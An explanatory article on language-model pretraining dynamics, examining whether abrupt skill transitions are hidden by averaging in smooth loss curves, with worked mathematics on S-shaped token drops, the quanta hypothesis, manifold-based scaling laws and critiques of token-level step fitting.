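# Why developmental stages blur when language models pretrain on natural text

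## What a training curve shows, and what counts as a stage

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the first and longest part of its training, it learns from a huge mix of web pages, books, papers and code. After each batch of text, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions a little. Researchers track this with a training curve, which plots the model's average error against training steps. On mixed text, the curve is mostly smooth, falling quickly at first and then more and more slowly. When a small network learns one well-defined task, the curve often stays flat for a long time and then drops steeply, sometimes more than once.

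One common explanation is that a language model also learns in steps, but there are thousands of them and averaging over all text hides them. Whether this is right depends on what the curve measures and what counts as a step or a stage.

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) gives a clean example of the single-task case. Its network is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, with only one layer and one attention head (the component that fetches information from earlier tokens). It takes sixteen numbers and must output sixteen more: a copy of the first number, then the sum of each neighbouring pair, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The network soon gets the copied number right but for a while gets little else right, so its error plateaus. Then the error suddenly drops to almost its best value. Even in this case, not everything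 inside the network changes suddenly. Between steps 50 and 150, the error barely moves while the share of attention on the correct inputs climbs steadily.

A single task doesn't guarantee a jump either. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten textbook algorithms and plotted the lowest error the models reached at each computing budget. Six of the ten tasks showed a clear slow phase followed by a fast one. One of these, finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, showed both phases with lists of 64 numbers but neither with lists of 8. When a network's weights start out very small, its error can alternate repeatedly between long plateaus and sharp drops as the function it computes grows more complex, according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025). Mathematicians have proved this only for restricted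 cases such as linear networks.

### From one prediction to the curve

At each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 and 0.01 costs 4.61. The average of these penalties over N tokens of test text is the cross-entropy loss:

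L = (1/N) · Σ −log p(token | the tokens before it)

A lower penalty is better. Some papers, including *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen), call the penalty on a single token its surprisal and use base-2 logarithms instead of natural ones, which only multiplies every value by about 1.44.

In a test text of ten tokens, a model might give five tokens a probability of 0.5, four a probability of 0.1, and the last one, a rare surname, 0.01. The penalties add up to 3.47 + 9.21 + 4.61 = 17.28, so the mean loss is 1.73. Later in training, the model uses the surname's appearance a few lines earlier to give it a probability of 0.5. The penalty on that token falls from 4.61 to 0.69, and the mean falls from 1.73 to 1.34. In a test set of a million tokens, the same improvement on one token would lower the mean by about four millionths.

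Over a whole run on mixed text the mean loss follows a regular formula. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights) on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. After an unsettled start, its loss on fresh text fell as a power law:

L(a) = k · a^(−α) + E

Here a is the number of training steps, k and α are constants fitted to the curve, and E is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. The same form also describes how loss falls with more data or a larger model. Under a power law, each doubling of a removes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap between the loss and E. If α were 0.3, every doubling would remove about 19% of the gap, whether from step 1,000 to 2,000 or from 100,000 to 200,000. The formula has no special point where one period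 ends and another begins, so the curve alone gives no grounds for dividing the run into periods.

A mean also can't be separated afterwards into the values that went into it. Finding out which predictions produced a given fall in loss requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at chosen points in training. Most of the work on this subject relies on two public collections. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released sixteen models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each with 154 checkpoints from training on about 300 billion tokens in a fixed order. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds nine more runs for each of five sizes. The second collection, OLMo, is a series of models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases with their training data and code. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published all the intermediate checkpoints of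 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 (2026) has since added Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model that combines attention with recurrent layers.

The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can tell how abrupt a change was. Apart from a cluster near the start, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or roughly 2.1 billion tokens. A change that takes 200 steps and one that takes 900 can look identical if both fall between the same two checkpoints.

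### Four claims that sound alike

People who write about stages in training may have any of four things in mind:

- One skill changes abruptly. A skill is an ability that improves prediction on some identifiable share of the text, and a transition is a change in one skill or prediction that is short compared with the training run.
- Skills appear in a regular order, the same from one run or model to the next.
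- The model as a whole passes through stages, that is, periods in which it behaves or is organised in one way, with a transition at either end.
- The aggregate curve, the loss averaged over all test text, has visible steps in it.

A model can go through a transition without entering a new stage. Suppose a model trains for 100,000 steps on recipes, railway timetables and chess records, with the chess records supplying one token in a thousand. In one run it learns chess notation between steps 40,000 and 40,300, in the next between steps 9,000 and 9,300, and everything else improves slowly throughout. Learning the notation is a transition, but it doesn't begin a new stage, because the order differs between runs and the rest of the model carries on as before. Even if the loss on every chess token fell by 2, the mean loss would fall by 0.002, which is too little to see on a plot.

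Or suppose that accuracy improves gradually on all three kinds of text, but always reaches 50% on recipes first, then on timetables, then on chess. The order is regular even though none of the improvements is abrupt.

Training can also have stages without sudden jumps in skill or a fixed order of skills, though such a case is stranger. A model could compute its predictions by one internal method until step 30,000, then switch within a few hundred steps to another method that is exactly as good. This change in how the model works would provide the transition needed to separate two stages, but the switch wouldn't show in the loss curve.

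A visible step is the easiest of the four to produce without the other three. When the engineers cut the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) at step 60,000, the loss on nearly every token drops slightly at once. This puts a kink in the curve, but the model gains no new ability. Real curves also have upward spikes, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) groups with training instabilities as a common and costly fault.

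A result that supports one of these claims may not support the others. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models on 91 small tasks, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital. They recorded each task's emergence time, the first checkpoint at which accuracy passes a chosen threshold. The order of emergence agreed closely between models from different developers. This is evidence for a regular order but not for any other claim on the list, and the researchers recognise this by explicitly setting aside the sharpness of emergence. A threshold gives a single emergence time to any curve that crosses it, however gradually the curve rises, and their checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart.

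The criterion "short compared with the training run" can also mislead. A Pythia run lasts 143,000 steps, so anything the model learns entirely within the first 1,000 takes up less than 1% of the run and counts as a transition, even if the change was smooth over those steps. The same change can look broad on a logarithmic time axis, which many studies use, so anyone who calls a change abrupt needs to state the axis.

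What counts as a stage is also unclear. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, divided the training of a language model with 3 million parameters into five stages, using an estimate of how many ways the weights can vary without affecting the loss. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. From then until step 6,500, it learned common short phrases. Over the next two stages, which ended at step 17,000, it developed the circuit that contains induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They found no significant change corresponding to the last stage.

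Their boundaries are the moments when the estimate briefly stops rising or falling, so each stage is a period of change. The definition above instead treats a stage as a period of sameness between two changes. The model's predictions came closest to plain word-pair statistics around step 900, which is a boundary in their scheme but would be the middle of a "word-pair stage" under the definition above. Both are reasonable ways to divide a run, but the steps where stages start and end in one don't carry over to the other. They don't claim that other transformers develop in the same way.

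Developers use "stage" in a third sense, to mean a period of training with its own recipe. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3's base models in three such stages, called pretraining, midtraining and long-context extension, and switched the data between them. A developmental stage, by contrast, has to arise while the recipe stays the same.

### Three senses of "blurred"

If a small model shows a clear stage and a large model on natural text doesn't, three different things may have happened.

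The transition may exist but be hidden by averaging. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that this is usually the case. They illustrate it with several S-shaped curves that drop sharply at different times but have a smooth average. The more curves go into the average, the less any single drop stands out. (The quanta hypothesis, on which a model's knowledge consists of many discrete skills, bases a theory of the power law on the same idea.) Chang and colleagues found direct evidence that averages conceal something of this kind. They followed a million individual tokens through five training runs and found that the loss on single tokens rose and fell suddenly while the loss on the whole corpus declined smoothly. If averaging is the only thing hiding the transitions, we can recover them by splitting the test text finely enough.

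The model may also acquire the skill gradually. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how a transformer with 300 million parameters comes to represent the numbers from 0 to 999 when it trains on about 10 billion tokens of web text. A simple linear classifier can tell from the finished model's internal representation of a number whether the number is odd or even and, with somewhat more errors, what its last digit is. Small transformers trained only on modular arithmetic (sums in which only the remainder counts) acquire this sort of number structure suddenly. In the language model, however, both the strength of the periodic pattern in the representations and the classifier's accuracy rose smoothly throughout training.

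This skill probably does grow gradually. But the classifier's accuracy is an average over a thousand numbers, and there could in principle be a separate small jump for each one. The same is true of any smooth curve for a single skill, so "gradual" means gradual at the finest level that someone has checked.

The last possibility is that the stage never occurs on this data. Grokking, the best-known case of late, sudden learning, happens when a small model sees the same examples many times. It memorises them first and finds the general rule only much later. Naidu and colleagues showed their models each example at most once. The models started out equally poor on training and test examples, and they never memorised first and generalised later. The standard Pythia models also saw their text about once, since they trained on 300 billion tokens from a collection of 334 billion. If their loss curves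 show no shift from memorising to generalising, the shift may not have happened.

The data can also lack what a structure needs to form. Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random, keeping only the overall frequency of each number. The periodic pattern still appeared in the model's representations, because the frequencies alone are enough to produce it. But the classifier now did no better than chance at telling odd numbers from even ones. A finer breakdown of the loss would not have revealed this distinction, because the model had never learned it.

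## How many abrupt changes add up to a smooth curve

The argument that averaging hides the steps has three premises:

- The model acquires each skill abruptly.
- The skills' learning times (the training steps at the centres of their transitions) lie scattered over the whole run.
- Each skill affects only a small share of tokens.

If all three premises hold, the mean loss falls smoothly, because no single transition moves it by much and the transitions don't happen together. But the scattered learning times and the small shares are enough to explain the smoothness. A model that learned every skill slowly would have an even smoother curve. So a smooth curve is no evidence that skills are learned abruptly, and researchers take that premise from small models.

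### Where the premises come from

The premise that each change is abrupt has a mathematical basis in work on child psychology. Children's knowledge can stay much the same for a long time and then reorganise quickly. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) looked for the simplest network that does the same. Their network has two layers of weights and only multiplies and adds. It receives an item, such as a canary, salmon, oak or rose, and must output the item's properties, such as whether it can move or has bark. The associations in the data break down into independent patterns called modes, each with a strength S. In this example, a strong mode separates animals from plants, while weaker ones separate the bird from the fish and the tree from the flower.

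If the weights start out small, the amount u of a mode that the network has learned by time t is

u(t) = S / (1 + (S/u₀ − 1) · e^(−2St/c))

where u₀ is the starting amount and c is a constant set by the learning rate. This is an S-shaped curve that stays near zero, climbs, and levels off at S. The shape comes from having two layers. The output depends on the product of the two sets of weights, and each set changes at a rate proportional to the size of the other. When both are tiny, neither grows much, but growth in one speeds up growth in the other until little error remains. A stronger mode goes through this sooner, so the network separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. With only one layer of weights there is no initial plateau. Every mode improves fastest at the start, and all of them finish at about the same time.

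Saxe and colleagues prove that the climb can be as sharp as you like, compared with the wait before it, if the starting weights are small enough. But the sharpness grows only with the logarithm of S/u₀, the ratio of a mode's final strength to its starting strength. If a mode starts at a thousandth of its final strength, the climb from 10% to 90% takes 64% as long as the wait for the halfway point. Starting at a millionth only reduces this to 32%. So even the mathematics that people cite for sudden learning allows for fairly gradual transitions.

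A 2022 conjecture extended the idea to language models. Small transformers often improve suddenly on tasks such as five-digit addition, possibly because the circuit responsible has several parts. Each part is of little use until the others work, so training strengthens them all slowly at first and then faster, much like the two layers in Saxe's network. A large model may contain many such circuits that form at different times. Its loss curve would then be the sum of many small drops, and regularities such as the power law would depend on the statistics of the whole population of circuits.

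### Adding up S-shaped drops

Wang and colleagues write this idea as a formula. They approximate the loss on token i at training step t by a single S-shaped drop:

ℓᵢ(t) ≈ (loss after the drop) + Δᵢ · [1 − σ((t − τᵢ)/sᵢ)], with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here Δᵢ is the size of the drop, τᵢ is the token's learning time, and sᵢ is a time scale that is small for abrupt drops. The loss takes about 4.4 times sᵢ to go from 10% to 90% of the drop. Δᵢ is negative for a token whose loss rises during training.

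The rate at which this loss falls is a hump centred on τᵢ, which they call a learning pulse. The hump is Δᵢ/(4sᵢ) high, and the area under it is Δᵢ. Making the drop twice as abrupt makes the hump twice as high and half as wide. The mean loss is the average of all the token losses, so the rate at which it falls is the average of all the humps. If the humps have nearly the same shape, g, once we slide them to a common centre, this average simplifies to

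−L′(t) ≈ ∫ p(τ) · g(t − τ) dτ

where p is the learning-time spectrum, the distribution of learning times over all tokens. Mathematicians call this operation a convolution. To carry it out, draw a histogram of the learning times, replace every entry with a copy of the hump, and add up the copies. Any detail of the histogram that is narrower than the hump blurs away, while broader features stay. Whether separate steps show up therefore depends on how wide the transitions are compared with the gaps between them.

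Suppose that equal drops of scale s follow one another at regular intervals of d steps. The slope of the mean loss then ripples around its average value. The height of the ripple, as a fraction of the average slope, is close to

2x / sinh(x), with x = 2π²s/d

as long as d isn't much larger than 4s. At d = 4s the ripple is about 14%, and at d = 2s it is about 0.2%. With s = 100 steps, so that each skill takes about 440 steps to go from 10% to 90%, the slope varies as follows:

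| Steps between learning times | Lowest slope (average = 1) | Highest slope (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (d = 2s) | 0.998 | 1.002 |
| 400 (d = 4s) | 0.86 | 1.14 |
| 800 (d = 8s) | 0.28 | 2.00 |

The steps are even harder to see in the loss than in its slope. At d = 4s, the loss deviates from a straight line by at most about 2% of the size of a single drop. The curve becomes a staircase only when the gaps are clearly longer than the transitions.

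The curve is much less smooth, however, if learning times fall at random, because some bunch together and others leave gaps. The slope then typically varies by a fraction √(d/6s) of its average, where d is now the average gap. At d = 2s this is 58%, compared with 0.2% for regular spacing. Reducing the variation to 1% would take about 1,700 transitions in every stretch of s steps.

This matters less for the loss curve than it may seem. If 1,000 equal skills were scattered at random over a run, the loss at the halfway point would typically differ from a straight line by 1.6% of its total fall, and each drop would account for 0.1% of that fall. Most people would call such a curve smooth. But if s were a thousandth of the run, the curve's slope would vary by about 40%, so plotting the slope as well as the loss would help anyone looking for hidden steps.

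### When one skill is large enough to see

Real skills differ in size, and a large one can stand out against many small ones. If a skill lowers the loss by Δ on a share f of tokens, then at the midpoint of its transition it adds

f · Δ / (4s)

to the rate at which the mean loss is falling. It shows in the curve if this is a sizeable fraction of the background slope, which is the rate at which everything else is lowering the loss at the time.

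For a loss L that follows a power law with exponent α and floor E, the background slope at step t is α · (L − E)/t. At step 10,000, with α = 0.3 and the loss still 1 above its floor, the slope is 0.00003 per step. A skill that lowers the loss by 1 on the tokens it affects, with s = 200 steps, adds 0.000125 per step if it affects 10% of tokens. The loss then falls about five times as fast as before, and the curve visibly bends. If the skill affects only 0.01% of tokens, it adds a thousandth as much, or 0.4% of the background slope, which is too little to see in the curve.

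Random variation would also hide the rare skill, which changes the mean loss by only 0.0001 in total. Each Pythia batch contains about 2.1 million tokens. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 3, the mean loss of a batch varies by about 0.002 by chance, twenty times the skill's effect. Measuring the loss on a fixed test text removes this noise, but the slope is still small.

In this example, a skill has to affect about 0.24% of tokens to raise the slope by a tenth. By step 100,000, the power law has flattened so much that a skill of the same size and abruptness is twenty times easier to see. But if later transitions are broader, as they are in Saxe's network, some or all of this advantage disappears.

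Skills can also become visible in the curve as a group. If the model learned a thousand skills at the same time, each affecting a different 0.01% of tokens, they would bend the curve as much as the skill that affects 10%. The premise that the model learns skills at scattered times rules this out, but that premise would fail if many skills depended on the same missing component.

### Why the sum might be a power law

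Scattered small drops can add up to almost any smooth falling curve, so they don't explain why language models follow a power law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed the quanta hypothesis to explain this. It has three parts. Prediction relies on discrete skills, or quanta, which a model either has or lacks. A well-trained model acquires the most useful ones first. And how often the skills come into use follows a power law: if we number them from the most to the least common, skill k matters for a share of tokens

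p_k ∝ k^−(β+1)

for some positive β.

In the simplest version, every token depends on exactly one skill. The loss on a token is B before the model has the skill and E afterwards. A model with the first n skills still has the higher loss on all tokens that depend on later ones, so its mean loss is

L(n) = E + (B − E) · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

For large n, the sum in brackets is close to the integral of the power law from n to infinity, which is proportional to n^−β. This gives

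L(n) ≈ E + C · n^−β

with a constant C. To turn this into a curve over training steps, we need to know when the model learns each skill. Michaud and colleagues assume that a skill that comes up half as often takes twice as long to learn. If the first skill takes T steps, skill n takes T · n^(β+1). Turned around, a model has learned about (t/T)^(1/(β+1)) skills by step t, and so

L(t) − E ∝ t^−β/(β+1)

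When β = 1, p_k is proportional to 1/k² and the predicted exponent in steps is 1/2. A model that learns the first skill by step 100 learns the tenth by step 10,000 and the twentieth by step 40,000. The skills it has not yet learned matter for 5.8% of tokens at step 10,000 and 3.0% at step 40,000. Quadrupling the number of steps therefore roughly halves the excess loss, consistent with the exponent of 1/2.

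The same example shows two ways late transitions can become hard to see. The model learns skills 10 and 11 at steps 10,000 and 12,100, a gap of 21% of the time elapsed, and skills 100 and 101 at steps 1,000,000 and 1,020,100, a gap of 2%. If each transition takes the same fraction of the time elapsed, late transitions overlap and merge, while the first few may remain distinct. If each transition takes the same number of steps, later ones are increasingly far apart, so the curve is made of separate abrupt changes, but these are too small to see because skill 100 affects only 0.006% of tokens.

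Language models have a much smaller exponent. Across the first six Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues found that loss fell with the number of parameters to the power −0.083. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, β is also 0.083, and the exponent in training steps should be 0.083/1.083, or about 0.077. Doubling the length of training would remove only 5% of the excess loss. They also grouped a language model's predictions by the skill they seemed to rely on, and found that the group sizes roughly matched the skill frequencies the theory requires. They call this result tentative.

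The all-or-nothing picture fits the losses of real models less well. If each token depended on one skill that the model either had or lacked, the losses would fall into two groups, one high and one low. In the Pythia models, losses near zero are the most common, but the rest spread over a wide range, and predictions of most tokens improve at several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that such tokens depend on more than one skill.

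### Tests on data with known skills

To observe the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 tasks that meets their assumptions. Each task is to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits in a string of 100 random bits is odd or even (their parity). A separate part of the input identifies the task, but the network has to learn which three bits matter for each one. Task frequencies follow a power law with β = 0.4.

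The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of task frequency, and the mean loss across tasks fell smoothly. This shows that abrupt learning of separate tasks can produce a smooth curve, at least on data designed for the purpose.

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) measured how strong the smoothing is. They gave a small network 64 tasks, and the answer to each was the parity of two bits. The second most common task came up half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. The network learned all 64 within 13,700 steps. The transition in the frequency-weighted mean loss was 22.6 times as broad as the transition in the median task.

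That ratio comes from only 64 tasks, the most common of which made up 21% of the examples. Language should have far more skills, most of them much rarer, so the smoothing could be far stronger there. The ratio also depends on the task frequencies and on how one measures the width of a transition, so it isn't an estimate for language models.

Their experiments also test the assumption behind the exponent β/(β+1), that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency. Among the 64 tasks, the model tended to learn the common ones first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. When the experiment was repeated with new starting weights or with the frequencies assigned differently, the correlation was between −0.63 and −0.77. In another experiment, with 60 tasks that built on one another, learning time was proportional to frequency to the power −0.98, close to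 the −1 that Michaud and colleagues assumed.

The predicted exponent was less accurate. Minniti and colleagues trained larger networks on about 4,000 tasks, with the frequencies set to produce a chosen β. Over the stretch of training they chose to fit, the exponents came within 10% to 27% of β/(β+1). But when they fitted the two halves of that stretch separately, the later half was always shallower. For β = 0.34, the predicted exponent was 0.25, but the earlier half gave 0.43 and the later half 0.12. So a curve can look straight on a logarithmic plot while its exponent changes, even when the data are built to produce a power law.

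A further experiment used 32 tasks that each needed two skills. The answer to each task was the NAND of two hidden bits, which is 0 if both bits are 1 and 1 otherwise. One hidden bit was an input bit used only in that task. The other was the parity of three input bits, and eight tasks shared each parity.

We can calculate in advance how much the loss falls as a model learns each hidden bit. A model that knows neither bit can only learn that the answer is 1 three times out of four, so its loss is 0.81 (using base-2 logarithms). If it knows one bit, its average loss is 0.5, because half the time that bit is 0 and settles the answer, and half the time it is 1 and the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it knows both bits, its loss is zero.

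In the task that Minniti and colleagues plotted, the network had learned the private bit by about step 750. The loss then stayed near 0.5 for roughly 10,000 steps and fell again when the network learned the shared parity. They point out that this was a single run, and that a loss at the predicted level doesn't prove that the network computes the two parts separately.

Parities may also be unusually favourable to the theory, because a model that knows only two of the three relevant bits can do no better than guess. For many abilities that matter for language, partial knowledge does help. A model that knows a few hundred French words predicts French text better than one that knows none, and it can learn more words one at a time. Minniti and colleagues acknowledge that complex skills may develop gradually, and they didn't test their theory on natural language.

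### What a smooth curve can't tell us

Suppose two models are tested on the same text of 1,000 tokens. In the first model, a different token's loss falls by 3 at each training step while the other losses stay the same. In the second, every token's loss falls by 0.003 at each step. Mean loss falls by 0.003 per step in both models, and after 1,000 steps every token's loss has fallen by 3. The two mean loss curves are identical, even though only the first model learns in jumps.

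This is true of any falling curve, because every such curve is the sum of enough tiny steps. The convolution formula has the same limitation, since narrow pulses spread over many learning times can give the same slope as broad pulses spread over fewer.

A power law doesn't show whether the parts are abrupt either. Minniti and colleagues show that if rarer skills also need more examples each, the exponent drops below β/(β+1), so different combinations of frequency and difficulty produce the same curve. Wang and colleagues consider two possible sources that involve no hidden steps. The power law could come from the optimisation process as a whole, or the loss on each token could itself follow a power law.

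There is already a well-developed theory of gradual improvement that doesn't assume networks learn separate skills. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) derives a power law by treating a network as approximating a smooth function, much as a surveyor approximates a hilly landscape with flat tiles. Smaller tiles fit better, but it takes more of them to cover the same ground.

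Suppose the landscape has D dimensions and each tile has side h. The number of tiles needed is proportional to h^−D. The gap between a flat tile and a smooth surface is proportional to h², and the loss above its floor is proportional to the square of the gap, or h⁴. If the number of tiles a network can fit is proportional to its number of parameters N, then

L(N) − E ∝ N^(−4/D)

D is the number of independent ways the features that matter for prediction can vary, not the size of the raw input. Sharma and Kaplan estimate it from the distances between neighbouring points in the network's internal representations. Doubling the parameters halves the excess loss when D = 4, but removes only about 7% of it when D = 40. In this account, a larger network predicts everything slightly better, and no ability appears suddenly.

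The formula worked well when small networks learned to imitate random networks with a known number of inputs, but it fitted language models only loosely. Their loss falls as the number of parameters to the power −0.076, which would require D to be about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. Language models therefore improve considerably faster with size than the theory predicts for a function without special structure. This is compatible with the theory, because 4/D is a lower limit on the exponent's magnitude and a function with special structure can be easier to approximate.

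The two accounts are closer when a problem splits into independent parts. A network can then approximate each part separately, and the exponent depends only on the part with the most dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed this on artificial data. These parts are somewhat like separate skills, although the network still learns each one by gradual refinement. Sharma and Kaplan also mention a less interesting explanation, that a transformer may mix several sets of features in one layer, making D look larger than it is.

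Their theory compares finished models of different sizes. To apply it to a single training run, we would have to assume that the tiles shrink steadily during training. That may not be true, because Saxe's network also moves from coarse distinctions to fine ones, but in waves.

Both accounts may be right about different data. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* derives them from a single model based on percolation theory, the study of how randomly linked points form clusters. In that model, a dataset is either one dominant low-dimensional landscape, which a network approximates more and more finely, or many separate clusters with power-law sizes, which the network learns one after another.

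The accounts differ in how the loss on a single token should change during training. If abruptly learned skills produce the curve, the loss on a token that depends on one skill should stay level, drop quickly, and level off again. If steadily finer approximation produces it, the loss on most tokens should fall gradually throughout the run.

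## Whether single predictions are learned abruptly in natural text

Saxe's network learns in S-shaped curves because its two layers strengthen each other. A skill in a language model may follow the same curve if it needs two parts that are useless without each other. To repeat a name from earlier in a text, for instance, a model has to find the right place and also copy what it finds there. Let a and b be the strengths of the two parts, and suppose the skill works in proportion to their product, with ab = 1 meaning that it works perfectly. If the skill matters for a share w of the training text, it contributes roughly this much to the loss:

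w · (1 − ab)² / 2

Plain gradient descent changes each weight at a rate proportional to how much a small increase in it would lower the loss:

da/dt = w · (1 − ab) · b

db/dt = w · (1 − ab) · a

If the two parts start equal they stay equal, and the product y = ab follows

dy/dt = 2wy(1 − y)

This is the same S-shaped curve as in Saxe's network, with w setting the speed. If y starts at y₀, it reaches one half at

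t = ln(1/y₀ − 1) / (2w)

We can measure the width of the transition as the time during which y grows at half its peak rate or faster. This "width at half height" is 1.76/w. If y starts at 0.001, it reaches the halfway point at 3.45/w, so the width is about half the learning time.

The learning time and the width of the transition are both proportional to 1/w, so if one skill comes up a tenth as often as another, the model learns it ten times later and over ten times as many steps. In a Pythia run of 143,000 steps, a skill with a learning time of 10,000 steps would have a width of about 5,100 steps, or less than 4% of the run. A skill with a learning time of 100,000 steps would have a width of about 51,000, more than a third of the run. So even in this toy model, only the early skills are learned abruptly relative to the length of the run.

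The plateau at the start also depends on both parts being weak. If b is already at full strength because an earlier skill needed it, then a grows fastest at the beginning and then slows. A large model that reuses its components may learn many skills this way.

The toy model has two weights and learns one skill by plain gradient descent. Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. Shrinking all the gradients by the same factor leaves Adam's updates unchanged, so with Adam the toy model would learn a rare skill as fast as a common one. In a real run, the gradients are noisy and many skills share each weight. Rare skills should still come later, but the toy model can't be used to estimate how much later.

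### Why cross-entropy could make learning gradual

The toy also uses squared error, whereas language models train on cross-entropy. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that cross-entropy can make loss fall slowly and smoothly even when there are no separate skills to learn. Its toy model has a single layer of weights that gives each possible output a score, and a softmax function that turns the scores into probabilities, as in the last layer of a language model. The model learns to imitate a fixed network of the same design that puts nearly all the probability on one output for each input.

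The weights soon point in roughly the right direction. After that, most of what remains is to make the scores larger, so that more of the probability goes to the favourite. If β is the typical size of the scores, the remaining loss is proportional to 1/β, and the pressure to increase β is proportional to 1/β². This gives

dβ/dt ∝ 1/β², so β ∝ t^(1/3) and loss ∝ t^(−1/3)

Liu and colleagues then measured the loss of Pythia models on web text and subtracted a fitted floor. They measured time as the sum of the learning rates so far, rather than the number of steps. Later in training, the loss followed a power law with exponents close to 1/3 at every model size, and OLMo models gave similar results. The typical size of the scores also grew at about the expected rate at first, but then stopped growing while the loss kept falling as before. The simple derivation doesn't explain this.

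An exponent of 1/3 is much larger than the 0.077 we derive from Pythia's model sizes under the quanta hypothesis. Part of this gap may come from how the floor is treated, since Liu and colleagues suspect that an earlier estimate of 0.095 was so low because it left the floor out.

The two toy models lead to very different loss curves for a single token. Suppose the network must choose between two outputs whose scores differ by βg. Its loss is ln(1 + e^(−βg)), which starts at 0.69. For the loss to fall from 90% to 10% of that value, βg must grow from 0.14 to 2.6, a factor of 18. Since β grows only as the cube root of time, this takes about 6,000 times as long as it took to reach the 90% mark. Closer decisions, with a smaller g, take longer to settle. So different predictions improve at different times, but none improves abruptly.

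### Fitting a step to every token

Wang and colleagues ran the largest test on natural text. They trained more than 110 models with 290 million to 6 billion parameters, on between 1 billion and 300 billion tokens. For the main test, they saved checkpoints of their 1.5-billion-parameter model and measured its loss on every token of a fixed test text. They then fitted a single falling S-shaped curve to each token's losses. They took the idea from *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024), which used such curves for whole abilities on synthetic data.

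In the examples Wang and colleagues show, the loss on a token stays high, falls within a limited stretch of training and then stays low. The same token's loss falls at about the same time in runs with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the starting weights and other random choices). The learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up, so cuts to it can't have caused these drops.

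The learning-time spectrum was heavy-tailed. The model learned many tokens early and fewer and fewer as training went on, roughly following a power law. The researchers tested whether this spectrum explains the loss curve by replacing each token's own pulse with one average pulse and convolving it with the spectrum. The result closely matched the measured slope of the mean loss. In smaller checks, with 19-million-parameter models trained on 3 billion tokens, the reconstruction accounted for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the slope.

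They got similar results when they replaced training steps with other measures of scale. They varied the amount of training data in one set of 50 runs and the size of the model in another set of 60. In these runs, a token's "learning time" is the amount of data, or the model size, at which its loss drops.

They also used the learning times to speed up training. They trained a 290-million-parameter model, estimated learning times for a billion candidate tokens, and ranked text samples by the share of their tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training from step 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked samples and fewer of the lowest-ranked ones. The loss on test text fell 11% faster than with the original mix.

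### How far the fits go as evidence

The speed-up shows that the learning times contain useful information, but they would be useful even if learning were gradual, as long as some samples improved more than others between steps 2,000 and 3,800. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fitted a smooth power law to each sample's loss and repeatedly chose the samples with the largest predicted improvement. This sped up training by a factor of 1.12, practically the same gain.

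The good fits are also weaker evidence than they seem, because an S-curve can fit a gradual change very well. If a token's loss fell in a straight line over the whole run, an S-curve that takes 88% of the run to get from 10% to 90% of the drop would account for 99% of the variation. The fitted drops must also be short to show that learning is abrupt. Wang and colleagues report a median sharpness (1/sᵢ in the notation used above) of 0.313 but don't give a unit. If it is per training step, a typical drop takes 14 steps, and only checkpoints a few steps apart could reveal it. If it is per checkpoint interval, a typical drop takes 14 intervals, which could be a large part of the run.

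They give no figures for how well the curves fit single tokens. The average of all the fitted curves closely matches the mean loss, but errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so individual fits could still be poor. The figures of 95.5% to 98.8% also concern the average, since they describe the slope of the mean loss.

The fits use training steps rather than their logarithm. A loss that follows a power law falls fastest at the start, so these fits would tend to show it as an early drop followed by a plateau. Some of the many "early" tokens could have losses that follow a power law.

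Noise can also make a change look more abrupt. If a token's loss declines gradually but fluctuates between checkpoints, the fitted drop will often land where a fluctuation happened to steepen the decline. Averaging thousands of such curves, aligned at their fitted drops, can produce a curve steeper than the true decline of any token. Grouping similar tokens first, as Kangaslahti and colleagues do, reduces the noise, but each group's curve is still an average over tokens.

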